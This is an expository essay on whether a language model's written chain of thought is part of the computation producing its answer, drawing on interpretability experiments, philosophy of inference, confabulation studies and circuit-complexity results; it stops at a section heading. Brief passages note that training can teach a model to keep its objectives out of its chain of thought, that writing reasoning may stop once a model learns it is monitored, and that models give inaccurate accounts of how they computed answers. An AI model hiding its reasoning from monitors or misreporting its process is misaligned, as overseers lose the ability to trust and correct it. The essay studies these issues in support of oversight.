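# Whether a model's stated reasoning and the computation producing its answer can be one process

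## The question and what would answer it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out a line of reasoning before they give an answer. They can also describe how they reached an earlier answer when a user asks. Both kinds of text read like a record of how the model computed its answer. Producing the text may be all or part of that computation, or the computation may happen elsewhere and the text may only accompany it. Which of these is true is an open question in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

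Written reasoning started in 2022 as a prompting trick. Models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems when users showed them worked examples or told them to think step by step. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" to produce such text without being asked. Researchers agree that the text improves answers but dispute what it is. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* collected views that are hard to reconcile. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI held that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, called the intermediate text "mumblings", closer to the words a person mutters to jog their memory than to an account of any reasoning.

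Many papers already assume an answer to this question. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning. It classified 21.7% of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, as treating the written reasoning as an account of a model's internal computation and basing a method or safety claim on it. If the written reasoning only accompanies the computation, a doctor or auditor who checks it is not checking how the model reached its answer.

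### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the input is "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. A program then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the end of the text. The network runs again on the longer text. If the added token was "all", the most likely next token is "the", with a probability of 0.77. Each run of the network, from input text to a set of probabilities, is called a forward pass, and the model needs one forward pass for each new token.

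Inside the pass, the model works with numbers rather than text. Most current models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers, and Jurafsky and Martin describe each input token as having its own column of layers above it. Each layer in the column produces a long list of numbers called the hidden state. A mechanism called attention lets a column take in information from the columns of earlier tokens, so the model can store an intermediate result in the hidden states above an early token and use it at a later one without putting it into words. But information can only move upward through the stack. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that in a standard transformer, the longest chain of dependent operations with no token in between is therefore proportional to the number of layers.

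The reader sees a written token as output, and every later pass of the model receives it as input. This loop makes it possible for writing to be part of the computation but doesn't guarantee it, because the network can give no weight to a token it receives.

### Chain of thought, self-explanation and justification

A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer and can read while producing the answer. A self-explanation is text about how the model reached an answer, written after the answer or on request. Only the chain of thought comes early enough to be a cause of the answer, so a self-explanation can at best describe the earlier computation correctly.

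Users of commercial systems often see neither a model's raw chain of thought nor the computation behind its answer. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models, according to Quanta Magazine. To show the reasoning behind its 2026 solution of the unit distance problem, a well-known question in geometry, OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had produced with another model. A flaw in such a summary may be absent from the original chain of thought.

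A justification shows that an answer is right, and it can do so without describing how anyone found the answer. A proof is valid whether the mathematician found it by deduction or by a guess that she tidied up later. Similarly, *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that an explanation of a model's output can be plausible and correct but still misdescribe the model, if the model reached the same conclusion in a different way.

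The standard vocabulary comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges can measure only plausibility, because a judge who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations wouldn't need them. Checking whether explanations make users more successful doesn't measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model reached its output.

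Researchers have to measure faithfulness through proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models. The stated reason for using proxies is that nobody can observe the decision process directly, although anyone with access to a model's weights can record every hidden state. Researchers lack a way to tell which of those states amount to a step of reasoning.

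### One multiplication, three processes

Suppose a model is asked for 47 × 36 and writes 1410 + 282 = 1692. The first number is 47 × 30 and the second is 47 × 6. At least three kinds of process could have produced this line.

The written steps may be steps of the computation. In that case, some forward passes produce 1410, others produce 282, and the passes that produce 1692 read those two numbers from the text and add them. If an experimenter changed 282 to 292 before the model went on, the answer would be 1702. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) calls this "CoT-as-computation", where CoT is short for chain of thought.

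The answer may also depend on the text even if the text describes the process only partly, or wrongly. For example, the network might add the two written numbers but also hold a rough estimate in its hidden states, 50 × 36 = 1800, which overrides any sum too far from it. Changing 282 to 292 would then change the answer from 1692 to 1702. Changing it to 982 would make the sum 2392, which is too far from the estimate, so the model would still write 1692. The answer would depend on both the text and an estimate that the text never mentions. Alternatively, the network might need the extra forward passes that come from writing more tokens but not use the digits at all. A row of dots would then work as well as the partial products, and Quanta Magazine reports a 2024 experiment in which dots worked as well as written steps. Someone who only deleted the steps would see the answers get worse and might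 wrongly conclude that the model relies on the arithmetic rather than on the extra passes.

Finally, the text may be an account separate from the computation that produced the answer. In that case, the hidden states already hold 1692 before the first step appears, from memorized data or an internal calculation, and the model then writes the steps that usually accompany such an answer. If 282 is changed to 292 in those steps, the model still answers 1692. This is commonly called post-hoc rationalization, even though the original steps are correct and fully justify the answer.

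The written line is the same in all of these cases, so reading it can't distinguish them. Telling them apart requires altering the text or looking inside the network.

Real models are not easy to classify either. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers, writing out the work one digit at a time, and changed single numbers in those steps. On average, the next number reflected the change in 39.3% of cases. When allowed to continue freely after a change, the model sometimes adjusted later steps to reach the right sum. For example, when the step 252 + 100 in the problem 252 + 175 was changed to 252 + 500, one continuation subtracted 325 to reach 427, the correct total. The network very likely made that subtraction to fit an answer it already had. In other runs, the planted error carried through to a wrong total,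 as expected if the model computes its answer from the written steps. Kang and colleagues conclude that the text is partly a cause of the answer and partly a justification of it. They caution that altering a step may push the network onto a different route, so a step that has no effect after tampering may still have had one in the undisturbed run.

### What the written numbers leave out

Even if 1410 and 282 are real intermediate results and the final passes add them, the text doesn't describe how the network got 282 from 47 × 6.

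Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied this kind of step in four open models. In the one they examined most closely, Llama3-8B, every whole number up to 1,000 is a single token, so the model produces a result like 282 in one forward pass. They found that it does so using a small set of neurons, about 200 in each of the middle and later layers, most of which respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. They found no trace of the schoolbook procedure. For 226 − 68, one neuron becomes active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and their small effects add up to make 158 the most probable answer. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics". It tested all four basic operations, so such a model presumably computes 47 × 6 in the same way.

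Even a model that learned from written steps may not go through those steps internally. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads to multiply four-digit numbers. The training examples at first included written partial products, so that 12 × 34 would appear as 48 + 360 = 408. The researchers then removed some of these tokens in each round of training until only the problem and the answer remained. The finished network got every product right, while ordinary training without the written steps reached less than 1% accuracy. The researchers found that the successful network used a different method from the written one. Its first layer multiplies pairs of single digits and stores the products in the hidden states above earlier tokens, and its second layer collects the products needed for each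 digit of the result.

Applied to 47 × 36, that method runs as follows. The units column gets 7 × 6 = 42, so the last digit is 2, with 4 to carry. The tens column gets 4 × 6 and 7 × 3, which make 45, and with the carry 49: write 9, carry 4. The hundreds column gets 4 × 3 = 12, with the carry 16, and the result is 1692. Neither 1410 nor 282 occurs anywhere. (The reverse-engineering is partial, and this network writes no steps at all, so it does not tell us what a large model does while it writes them.)

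So the words and the computation can be one process at the level of the sequence, where 1410 and 282 both feed the sum, without being one process inside each step. "47 × 6 = 282" may be a true intermediate result, while "I multiplied 7 by 6, wrote down 2 and carried 4" is a claim about the inside of the step and may well be false. Barez and colleagues cite a similar case, in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found a mixture of addition features and something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying.

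Barez and colleagues count a text as faithful if it is a correct causal abstraction of the computation, meaning that it names the causes that matter and gets their relations right. It need not describe the whole computation. They set four conditions. The steps must be causally relevant, so that changing one changes the conclusion. The conclusion must causally depend on the reasoning, and not on some underlying factor. The text must include all the critical causes. And the reasoning must be sound by the usual standards, such as logic. The last condition fits poorly with the others, as they half admit, because a text that exactly records a model's bad reasoning is faithful but unsound. Soundness matters in a justification, but only the other three conditions bear on whether the stated reasoning and the computation can be one process.

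Disagreements start over completeness. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a verbal explanation is a compressed version of the reasoning and can't reasonably be expected to include every influence. They suggest that, in practice, the text has enough detail if an outside observer could use it to arrive at the same prediction. By that test, 1410 + 282 is enough, even if a hidden estimate of 1800 serves as a check. By the stricter test, the answer depends on whether the estimate counts as a critical cause, since it makes no difference unless someone tampers with the numbers. Both answers seem defensible. Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree seems right, because any explanation short of the full computation loses information, and a search for counterexamples will therefore always find some.

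### Three hypotheses about what carries the reasoning

These distinctions concern a single text. A broader question is what drives multi-step reasoning in language models, and *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) frames the dispute as three rival hypotheses.

According to the text hypothesis (Wang's H2), the written chain carries the reasoning, and hidden states matter mainly because they generate that chain. If so, changing what the written steps say should affect answers more strongly and reliably than any other intervention, and when the answer becomes settled should closely track the text. In the example, 1692 should not be recoverable from the hidden states before the partial products are written.

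Under the hidden-state hypothesis (H1), reasoning takes place in the trajectory of hidden states, and the text is a partial interface that sometimes reflects those states and sometimes influences them. H1 predicts that a model often commits to an answer before it writes the corresponding text, or independently of that text, and that changing the right hidden states alters the reasoning even where the text is incomplete or missing. Wang claims that particular hidden states hold intermediate results of the task. This is narrower than the trivially true claim that hidden states produce every token.

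The third possibility (H0) is that the form hardly matters and most of the gain comes from additional serial computation. If so, equal amounts of extra computation should bring roughly equal gains, whether the model uses them for sensible steps, filler, or searching through several attempts.

Evidence for the hidden-state hypothesis would not show that chains of thought are false, because a text can accurately report a process that happens elsewhere. The three hypotheses also don't cover every position. Kambhampati argues that a model's "mumblings" help by making a useful continuation more likely, and he allows that related words may help more than unrelated ones. His view is somewhere between attributing the benefit to the text and attributing it to computation alone.

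Much of the existing evidence cannot distinguish between the three hypotheses. A model that writes 1410 + 282 before its answer differs in several ways from one that answers at once: it has relevant text in its input, it has run more forward passes, and its hidden states have taken a different course. If it is right more often, each hypothesis can explain the result. A fair test has to hold the amount of computation fixed while varying the content of the text or the hidden states. Counting tokens is not enough to do this, because models can use computation in other ways. Wang's own accounting also includes calls to a checking program and the exploration of alternative branches.

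Wang's minimal design has six conditions. The first is a baseline. In the second, the experimenter changes relevant content in the written steps, such as 282 to 292, and the third is a control with text of the same length but no relevant content. The fourth changes the hidden states that seem to hold an intermediate result, and the fifth is a control that makes a sham change of similar size using a similar amount of computation. The sixth only adds computation, for instance by sampling several answers and taking the most common one. If changing the text shifts the answers and its control does not, that favours the text hypothesis. If changing the hidden states shifts the answers and its control does not, that favours the hidden-state hypothesis. If the sixth condition recovers most of the gains, added computation is the better explanation. The researchers also need to measure when the answer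 becomes settled, since accuracy alone may not distinguish the text hypothesis from the hidden-state one, and to state before the experiment which results would count against their preferred hypothesis. On the evidence so far, Wang favours hidden states as a default working hypothesis, which may not hold for every task.

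## Arguments from what reasoning is

Only experiments can decide between Wang's three hypotheses, but some philosophers and AI researchers have tried to answer part of the question by asking what reasoning or explaining is. On one view, anything that reasons must explain things to itself. On the opposing view, an explanation that a language model generates cannot even describe the process that produced the answer, let alone be that process.

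### The explanation hypothesis

Thórisson (2021), in *The ‘Explanation Hypothesis’ in General Self-Supervised Learning*, argues that a machine able to learn about many kinds of things without a teacher must generate explanations. He assumes a world with far more elements and relations than the learner could ever list. The learner sees a small part of it at a time and has limited memory.

Suppose such a learner comes across a flamingo for the first time. It knows almost nothing about the bird, and its designers could not have supplied the right categories in advance, so it has to form hypotheses. The bird might be pink because of what it eats or because its parents were pink. Many first hypotheses will be wrong, so the learner must be able to revise or drop them.

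To do better than random guessing, the learner has to work out which of its existing knowledge is relevant and use it. Its knowledge of diets may be relevant here, but probably not its knowledge of washing dishes. Nobody could list in advance what is relevant to every new phenomenon. In Thórisson's notation, the relevant part *k* of the learner's knowledge *K* depends on its measurements of the new phenomenon and its active goals at that moment. Both change from case to case, so the learner must compute *k* on the spot. To do that, it needs grounds for treating one piece of knowledge as more relevant than another, and Thórisson counts working from such grounds as argument.

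He calls this abduction, reasoning from an observation to something that would account for it. The word covers both thinking up a possible explanation and choosing the best of several, and his argument uses both senses. A learner with partial information will at some point hold conflicting hypotheses, and it is learning successfully only if such conflicts become fewer over time. It therefore has to use arguments from experience to choose between the diet and parentage hypotheses, for example by changing the bird's food and watching its colour. Thórisson calls a coherent set of such arguments an explanation, and concludes that a general learner can't avoid generating explanations. He adds more tentatively that it may have to compare its methods of explaining in the same way, since some will work better than others.

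He concludes from this that a general learner must reason, because weighing hypotheses against evidence is reasoning. He also thinks it must represent causes as well as correlations, and build its knowledge out of small models that combine into larger ones. Finally, he thinks it needs some capacity for reflection, meaning that it can inspect pieces of its own knowledge, because otherwise it could not pick out two hypotheses and compare them.

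Thórisson argues that a learner could not manage all this without reasoning. Information about anything new arrives in bits, so the learner must store it in separate parts and rank them by the evidence, and whatever ranks them does the job of reasoning. Others might object that he assumes a "language of thought", an inner code with something like a grammar. He accepts one only in the loosest sense, that mental operations follow rules of some kind. To critics who say that arguments presuppose a notion of truth, he replies that sets of arguments can be judged by usefulness instead, with a better set giving correct predictions more often and contradicting itself less often.

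Animals and neural networks are harder cases for Thórisson. A rabbit can find its way through a forest without explaining anything to anyone, but he holds that rabbits do rely on explanations, in a limited form that the rabbit itself may be unable to access. He wrote in 2021 that neural networks learn everything in one training run and can't address separate pieces of their knowledge, so "they don't explain anything to themselves or others".

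The rabbit example shows that the hypothesis is only loosely connected to stated reasoning. Thórisson explicitly excludes explanation to others and allows both the evidence and the arguments to be implicit. A system could therefore satisfy the hypothesis without putting anything into words, or while giving others a false account of what it was doing.

Part of the conclusion is also true by definition. If any process that uses evidence to favour one hypothesis over another counts as arguing, and a coherent set of arguments is an explanation, then a learner that chooses between hypotheses on evidence necessarily explains. On a loose enough reading, even the arithmetic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B would count as arguing for an answer. Thórisson would presumably reject this reading, because he requires pieces of knowledge that the system can address separately, and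 this requirement is the part of the hypothesis that is not true by definition.

Once these points are granted, the remaining claim is that a system that copes with novelty must be designed to keep its hypotheses apart, test them against evidence and have some access to why it preferred one of them. This is plausible, and such a system would contain the information needed for a true explanation, but its stated explanation might not use that information. Thórisson names AERA and NARS, two systems built around explicit reasoning, as candidates for studying the hypothesis. The claim is also about learning, and a model may not need any new hypotheses to multiply 47 by 36.

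Reasoning models complicate what Thórisson wrote about neural networks. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, point out that these models use their own text as a scaffold, trying a path, finding mistakes in it and trying another. A written hypothesis is a separate piece that the network can return to and reject, which is roughly what Thórisson thought networks lacked. In such a model, the chain of thought may be where the internal explaining happens. The explanation hypothesis allows this but doesn't require it, since a network might also keep its hypotheses separate in hidden states.

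### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian (2012) argues in *What is inference?* that inferring one thought from another takes more than the first causing the second. He gives the example of a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think about how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought causes the second, but he hasn't inferred one from the other. Under what Boghossian calls the taking condition, a thinker must also take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that. If he is right, anyone who infers something has some grasp of their reason for it, so it can look as though every inference comes with its own explanation.

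In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, Boghossian (2019) defends the condition mainly on the grounds that people can be responsible for how they reason but not for the associations that occur to them. The condition also explains why nobody seems able to infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from them, but an ordinary person can't see that without a proof. Boghossian restricts the claim to reasoning that a person does, and excludes automatic processes such as those in the visual system, though psychologists often call these inferences too.

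The classic difficulty for this view comes from Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. The premises are that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing. The conclusion is that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles adds a third premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion must be true. The tortoise grants this premise too, but asks why it must now accept the conclusion. Achilles needs a fourth premise to connect the first three to the conclusion, then a fifth to connect those four, and so on.

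If taking the premises to support the conclusion means believing one more statement, and that statement serves as a premise, the taking condition leads to the same regress. The thinker would need yet another belief to get from the enlarged set of premises to the conclusion.

Carroll's regress also implies that a text can't be the whole of a reasoning process. Suppose a model has written 47 × 30 = 1410 and 47 × 6 = 282. It could add that 47 × 36 is the sum of these two products. That would make the text a better justification, but something would still have to produce 1692 from the longer text, and a written description of that step would only be another line for the network to act on. Something unwritten has to carry out each step, and in a language model this is the forward pass. The conclusion holds for any model and any chain of thought, but it is modest, because the text can still be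 part of the process.

Boghossian considers several ways around the regress. One proposal is that a premise is someone's reason if they would cite it when asked. He rejects this because a reason has to have helped cause the conclusion. What people would say can be very good evidence about their reasons, but it doesn't determine what those reasons are. Likewise, 1410 and 282 aren't causes of a model's answer of 1692 just because the model would cite them when explaining it. Another proposal is that inferring means following a rule. But following a rule, such as answering every email immediately, seems to require noticing that the rule applies and inferring what it requires, so the proposal already relies on inference. In the 2019 paper, Boghossian is inclined to think that the taking must be based on an intuition that the premises support the conclusion.

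In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) reject the condition that a person making an inference must take the premises to support the conclusion. Children seem able to reason without having the concept of one claim supporting another. A belief about support would also have to be rational, and it is hard to see what could make it rational except further inference. McHugh and Way distinguish taking a premise to support a conclusion from treating it that way, which means handling it in a way that would be appropriate only if it did support the conclusion. They find it plausible that inference involves treating, which requires no thought about support. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, also argues that the condition can't plausibly explain all the knowledge that people ordinarily gain by inference.

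The critics seem to have the better case, at least for quick everyday inferences. Even if Boghossian is right, his view ties reasoning only loosely to stated reasons, since he accepts that people may find it hard to say exactly how their premises justify a conclusion. The idea of treating something as a premise is also easier to apply to a language model. If changing a written number changes the answer to match, the model is treating that number as a premise, whether or not it grasps anything. Kempt and Lavie similarly argue that reasoning can be learned as a behaviour, without human-like understanding, by imitating people who think out loud and then refining the result. They count this "simulated reasoning" as a form of reasoning, although they think it is brittle because the models lack grounding and common sense. Whether it counts as reasoning doesn't affect whether the text is a cause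 of the answer.

### What people get wrong about their own reasons

If grasping one's reasons were part of reasoning, we might expect people to report their reasons accurately. Experiments in psychology suggest that people often can't consciously take apart and inspect habits of thought that have become fast and automatic, though Thórisson assumes they can.

The best-known evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it might have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it. In another study, students memorized pairs of words, some of them chosen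 to bring a particular answer to mind. Those who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across all the questions, the word pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. The students tended to give other reasons for their answers, for example that Tide was the best-known detergent.

Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who only heard a description of such an experiment often gave the same reasons as the participants. They inferred that participants had no special access to the causes of their judgements and relied on common beliefs about what usually causes such judgements. Reports based on these beliefs are true only when the beliefs happen to fit the case.

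Psychologists have challenged both the studies and the conclusion. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may have been right to say that position did not affect their choice. People tend to examine such a row from left to right. A shopper who compares each pair with the one before, and prefers the newer pair if it seems no worse, will end up choosing a pair on the right without considering position. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that the accuracy of people's reports about their thinking depends on when and how researchers ask. People who think aloud during a task can report fairly well what they are attending to, but people asked afterwards why they did something may have to guess.

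Choice-blindness studies avoid the dispute about what caused the choice. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% when the researchers also counted suspicions that came out later. In the rest, participants explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing details that appeared only in the photograph they had been handed, such as earrings.

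People can evidently produce convincing reasons that played no part in their choice, but the human evidence doesn't show that they must, or how often they do so when nobody has swapped anything. Better questioning also helps people detect the swaps. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013 with an interviewer who helped some participants describe in detail how they had made their choice, and those participants detected 80% of the swaps.

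It also concerns reports made after a choice, so it is a closer parallel to a model's self-explanations than to its chain of thought. A long proof is a better human comparison for chain of thought. Boghossian notes that people can't hold all the steps of such a proof in mind, so they write them down and look them over, and what they see on the page is part of the full explanation of how they reach the conclusion. The writing helps produce the conclusion even if the mathematician could not say where the idea for any particular step came from.

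Barez and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson as a parallel to unfaithful chains of thought, but warn against assuming that language models think like people. They also argue that it is fair to demand more of models than of humans, for three reasons. Investigators can check human testimony in critical fields against documents and other direct evidence, while users often rely on chains of thought without checking them. Training can teach a model, deliberately or not, to keep its objectives out of its chain of thought. Finally, researchers may inspect a model's hidden states, but can't inspect a person's thoughts at will.

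### Whether a generated explanation can describe its own source

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the replies models give when asked to explain an answer are not explanations. When a user asks why a model produced an output, the program runs the same network again without examining how it computed the first output. A real explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, weights or hidden states involved, and Sarkar argues that the reply can't reflect this information if the model has no access to it. He calls such replies "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to describe. In his view, asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt makes no difference.

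The argument depends on that "if", and the condition is only partly true of a standard transformer. When the explanation follows the answer in the same conversation, attention gives the network access to hidden states at earlier tokens, including those that produced the answer, and so to information about the process. But each layer can use only what the layer below computed at those tokens, so when a result first appeared near the top of the stack, few layers remain to process it further. And if a user pastes the answer alone into a new conversation, the original states are gone. The network may not use the information it has access to, but that access shows that a grounded self-explanation isn't ruled out in principle.

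An explanation could be correct even without access to the process it describes. The people who had only heard about Nisbett and Wilson's experiments could have named the right cause if their general beliefs had been more accurate. Similarly, a model trained on accurate descriptions of how networks do arithmetic might describe its own arithmetic correctly. Sarkar could fairly reply that this description would still not be based on the particular run. His argument therefore shows that a model's having given an answer is no reason by itself to trust its explanation of that answer, but not that the explanation must be false.

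Sarkar's argument is also weak when applied to a chain of thought, because a model that computes its answer from the written steps doesn't need to inspect its own workings for those steps to be correct. He holds models to a stricter standard than is usual for people. He acknowledges that human explanations rarely mention neurons and still serve everyday purposes well, and he thinks a model's justifications can be useful too, if the interface makes clear that they do not describe the mechanism.

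Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought will leave out influences on the answer, because a transformer processes information in many components at once and a sequential narrative can capture at most one of the many paths operating at the same time. Asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may recognize a memorized fact, find the numbers in the multiplication table for 8 and compute the division, all in parallel, but a written solution usually presents a single path. These paths can also be redundant. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which deleting the step 144 = 12 × 12 from a derivation of √144 left the answer unchanged, and a finding that when researchers block one path through a network, another can take over.

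The claim about "at most one" path seems too strong. A sentence can report that several things happened at once. For example, "I remembered that 24 ÷ 3 is 8, and the multiplication table agreed" describes two parallel routes, one after the other. If a model rarely writes such sentences, that is because of how developers trained it; the difference in form doesn't rule them out. A full description of every component would be impractically long, but Barez and colleagues' own definition of faithfulness doesn't require one.

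The parallel computation that Barez and colleagues describe takes place within a forward pass, but the passes themselves run one after another, so a chain of thought could still be accurate about the order of its main steps. They acknowledge a similar view, that the written reasoning is a necessary part of the computation in complex tasks, and respond that faithfulness needs checking task by task. They also note that much of the evidence for their structural argument comes from smaller models, though they expect the mismatch to persist in larger ones because the basic architecture is the same.

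Their argument gives a good reason to expect omissions, and together with Carroll's regress it means that a chain of thought will always leave something out. How much it can leave out depends on how much a network can compute in a single pass before writing something down.

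## The argument from limited serial computation

During a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can take before it writes a token. Longer inputs don't raise this limit. A 60-layer model that reads 100,000 tokens performs an enormous number of operations in parallel, but no chain of dependent steps can be longer than the 60 layers allow.

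Whether 60 layers are enough depends on how many steps the task requires in sequence, which can be far fewer than the usual method takes. Adding 1,024 numbers one at a time takes 1,023 successive additions, but adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on, takes only ten rounds of simultaneous additions. Other tasks seem to have no such shortcut. One example is deciding whether a conclusion follows from a few starting facts and a long list of rules of the form "if A and B, then C". Each deduction may need the result of the previous one, and nobody knows a general way to do them all in a few rounds.

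In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) use this bottleneck to argue for reading chains of thought to oversee AI systems. They distinguish a necessity to think out loud from a propensity to do so. The necessity applies to tasks that a transformer can't complete without using text as working memory. The propensity is a habit. For example, a model that could multiply 47 by 36 in a single pass may still write out the partial products.

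We can infer something about what the text must be only if the model needs to write out its reasoning, not if it does so out of habit. A habit can disappear, for instance if developers reward short chains of thought or if a model learns that someone monitors them. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the successful monitoring so far depended on the model needing to write out its reasoning. The usual faithfulness tests don't help much to settle this, because they mostly use simple question answering, where the model may not have needed to write anything.

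### What shallow circuits can compute

Complexity theorists make the bottleneck precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a loop-free arrangement of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes even with unlimited parallelism.

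The class TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input length *n* grows and whose size grows no faster than some power of *n*. The gates may take any number of inputs, and some may be majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) report that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided it stores numbers to a precision of about log *n* bits.

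The proof replaces the transformer with a circuit. Each operation inside a layer can be carried out by a small circuit of constant depth. Averaging over many tokens, as attention does, is the operation that needs majority gates. Stacking the circuits for all the layers gives a deeper circuit, but its depth is still constant because the number of layers is fixed. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰ even if its width, or the number of padding tokens in its input, grows as a power of *n*. So filler such as rows of dots can give a network more parallel computation, but not more depth.

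Written steps change the picture, and how much they change it depends on how many there are.

| Written steps, for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Everything solvable in linear time, and nothing that needs much more than quadratic time |
| Some power of *n* | Exactly P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |
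| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

These results use slightly different idealizations of attention. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) is the source of the fourth row and adds that running so many passes of a large model is probably impractical. A simple example helps explain the second row. With a vocabulary of two symbols, 20 written tokens allow only about a million chains, and a wide, shallow circuit can check all of them at once.

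The proofs for the longer chains show that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape and moves one cell left or right at each step. The transformer has no tape, so each token it writes records which symbol the machine wrote and which way it moved. Suppose the machine starts at cell 0, writes *a* and moves right, writes *b* and moves right, then writes *c* and moves left. To continue, the network must determine which symbol is now under the machine's head. It adds up the moves (+1, +1, −1) to get the head's position, cell 1. It then finds the last step at which the head was there, the second, and reads off *b*. Each of these operations takes only a few layers, so one forward pass can carry out one step of the machine.

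This construction proves that text and computation can be one process. The written record is the machine's memory, so changing a token would change the rest of the run. But mathematicians chose this network's weights by hand, and ordinary training may not produce a network that works this way. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues likewise caution that, for serial computation in general, generating many tokens gives a transformer the potential to go beyond TC⁰, but a given model may not use that potential.

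Some evidence suggests that trained networks can benefit in the way the theory predicts. Li and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), trained shallow transformers to add sequences of numbers in modular arithmetic, where totals wrap around like hours on a clock. The networks did reasonably well on short sequences when they got the running totals only as hints. They did much better when they wrote the totals out, especially on long sequences.

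### The unproved part

The table proves that writing is sometimes necessary only if P contains a problem outside TC⁰. Nobody has shown that it does, and Kolaitis and Sengupta listed the question as open in August 2026. The usual argument assumes that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, the class of problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to log *n*. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) calls this conjecture widely believed. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives a concrete example. Under standard assumptions of this kind, a transformer without written steps should be unable to tell, in general, whether two points in a network are connected when given a list of its links.

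Kolaitis and Sengupta also describe transformers with written steps as strictly more powerful than those without. One of the results they cite, by Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), does not depend on an unproven conjecture, but it applies only to networks of limited width.

Recent results are a reason to treat widely believed conjectures with some care. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the Exponential Time Hypothesis false. This hypothesis sets a limit on how fast any program can solve certain logic puzzles, and many results in computer science had relied on it. A different conjecture was confirmed a month later. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes two AI-generated proofs, from Anthropic and OpenAI, of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus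 NP problem. Neither result settles whether TC⁰ equals P.

Even if the two classes were equal, the practical argument would probably still hold in a weaker form, because a shallow circuit for a serial problem might need far more gates than any real network has.

I think the bigger limitation in most uses of these theorems is that the theorems concern inputs that grow without limit. A real model has a fixed number of layers and a maximum input length, and the theorems don't establish at what problem size a particular 60-layer model has too few layers.

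### Opaque serial depth

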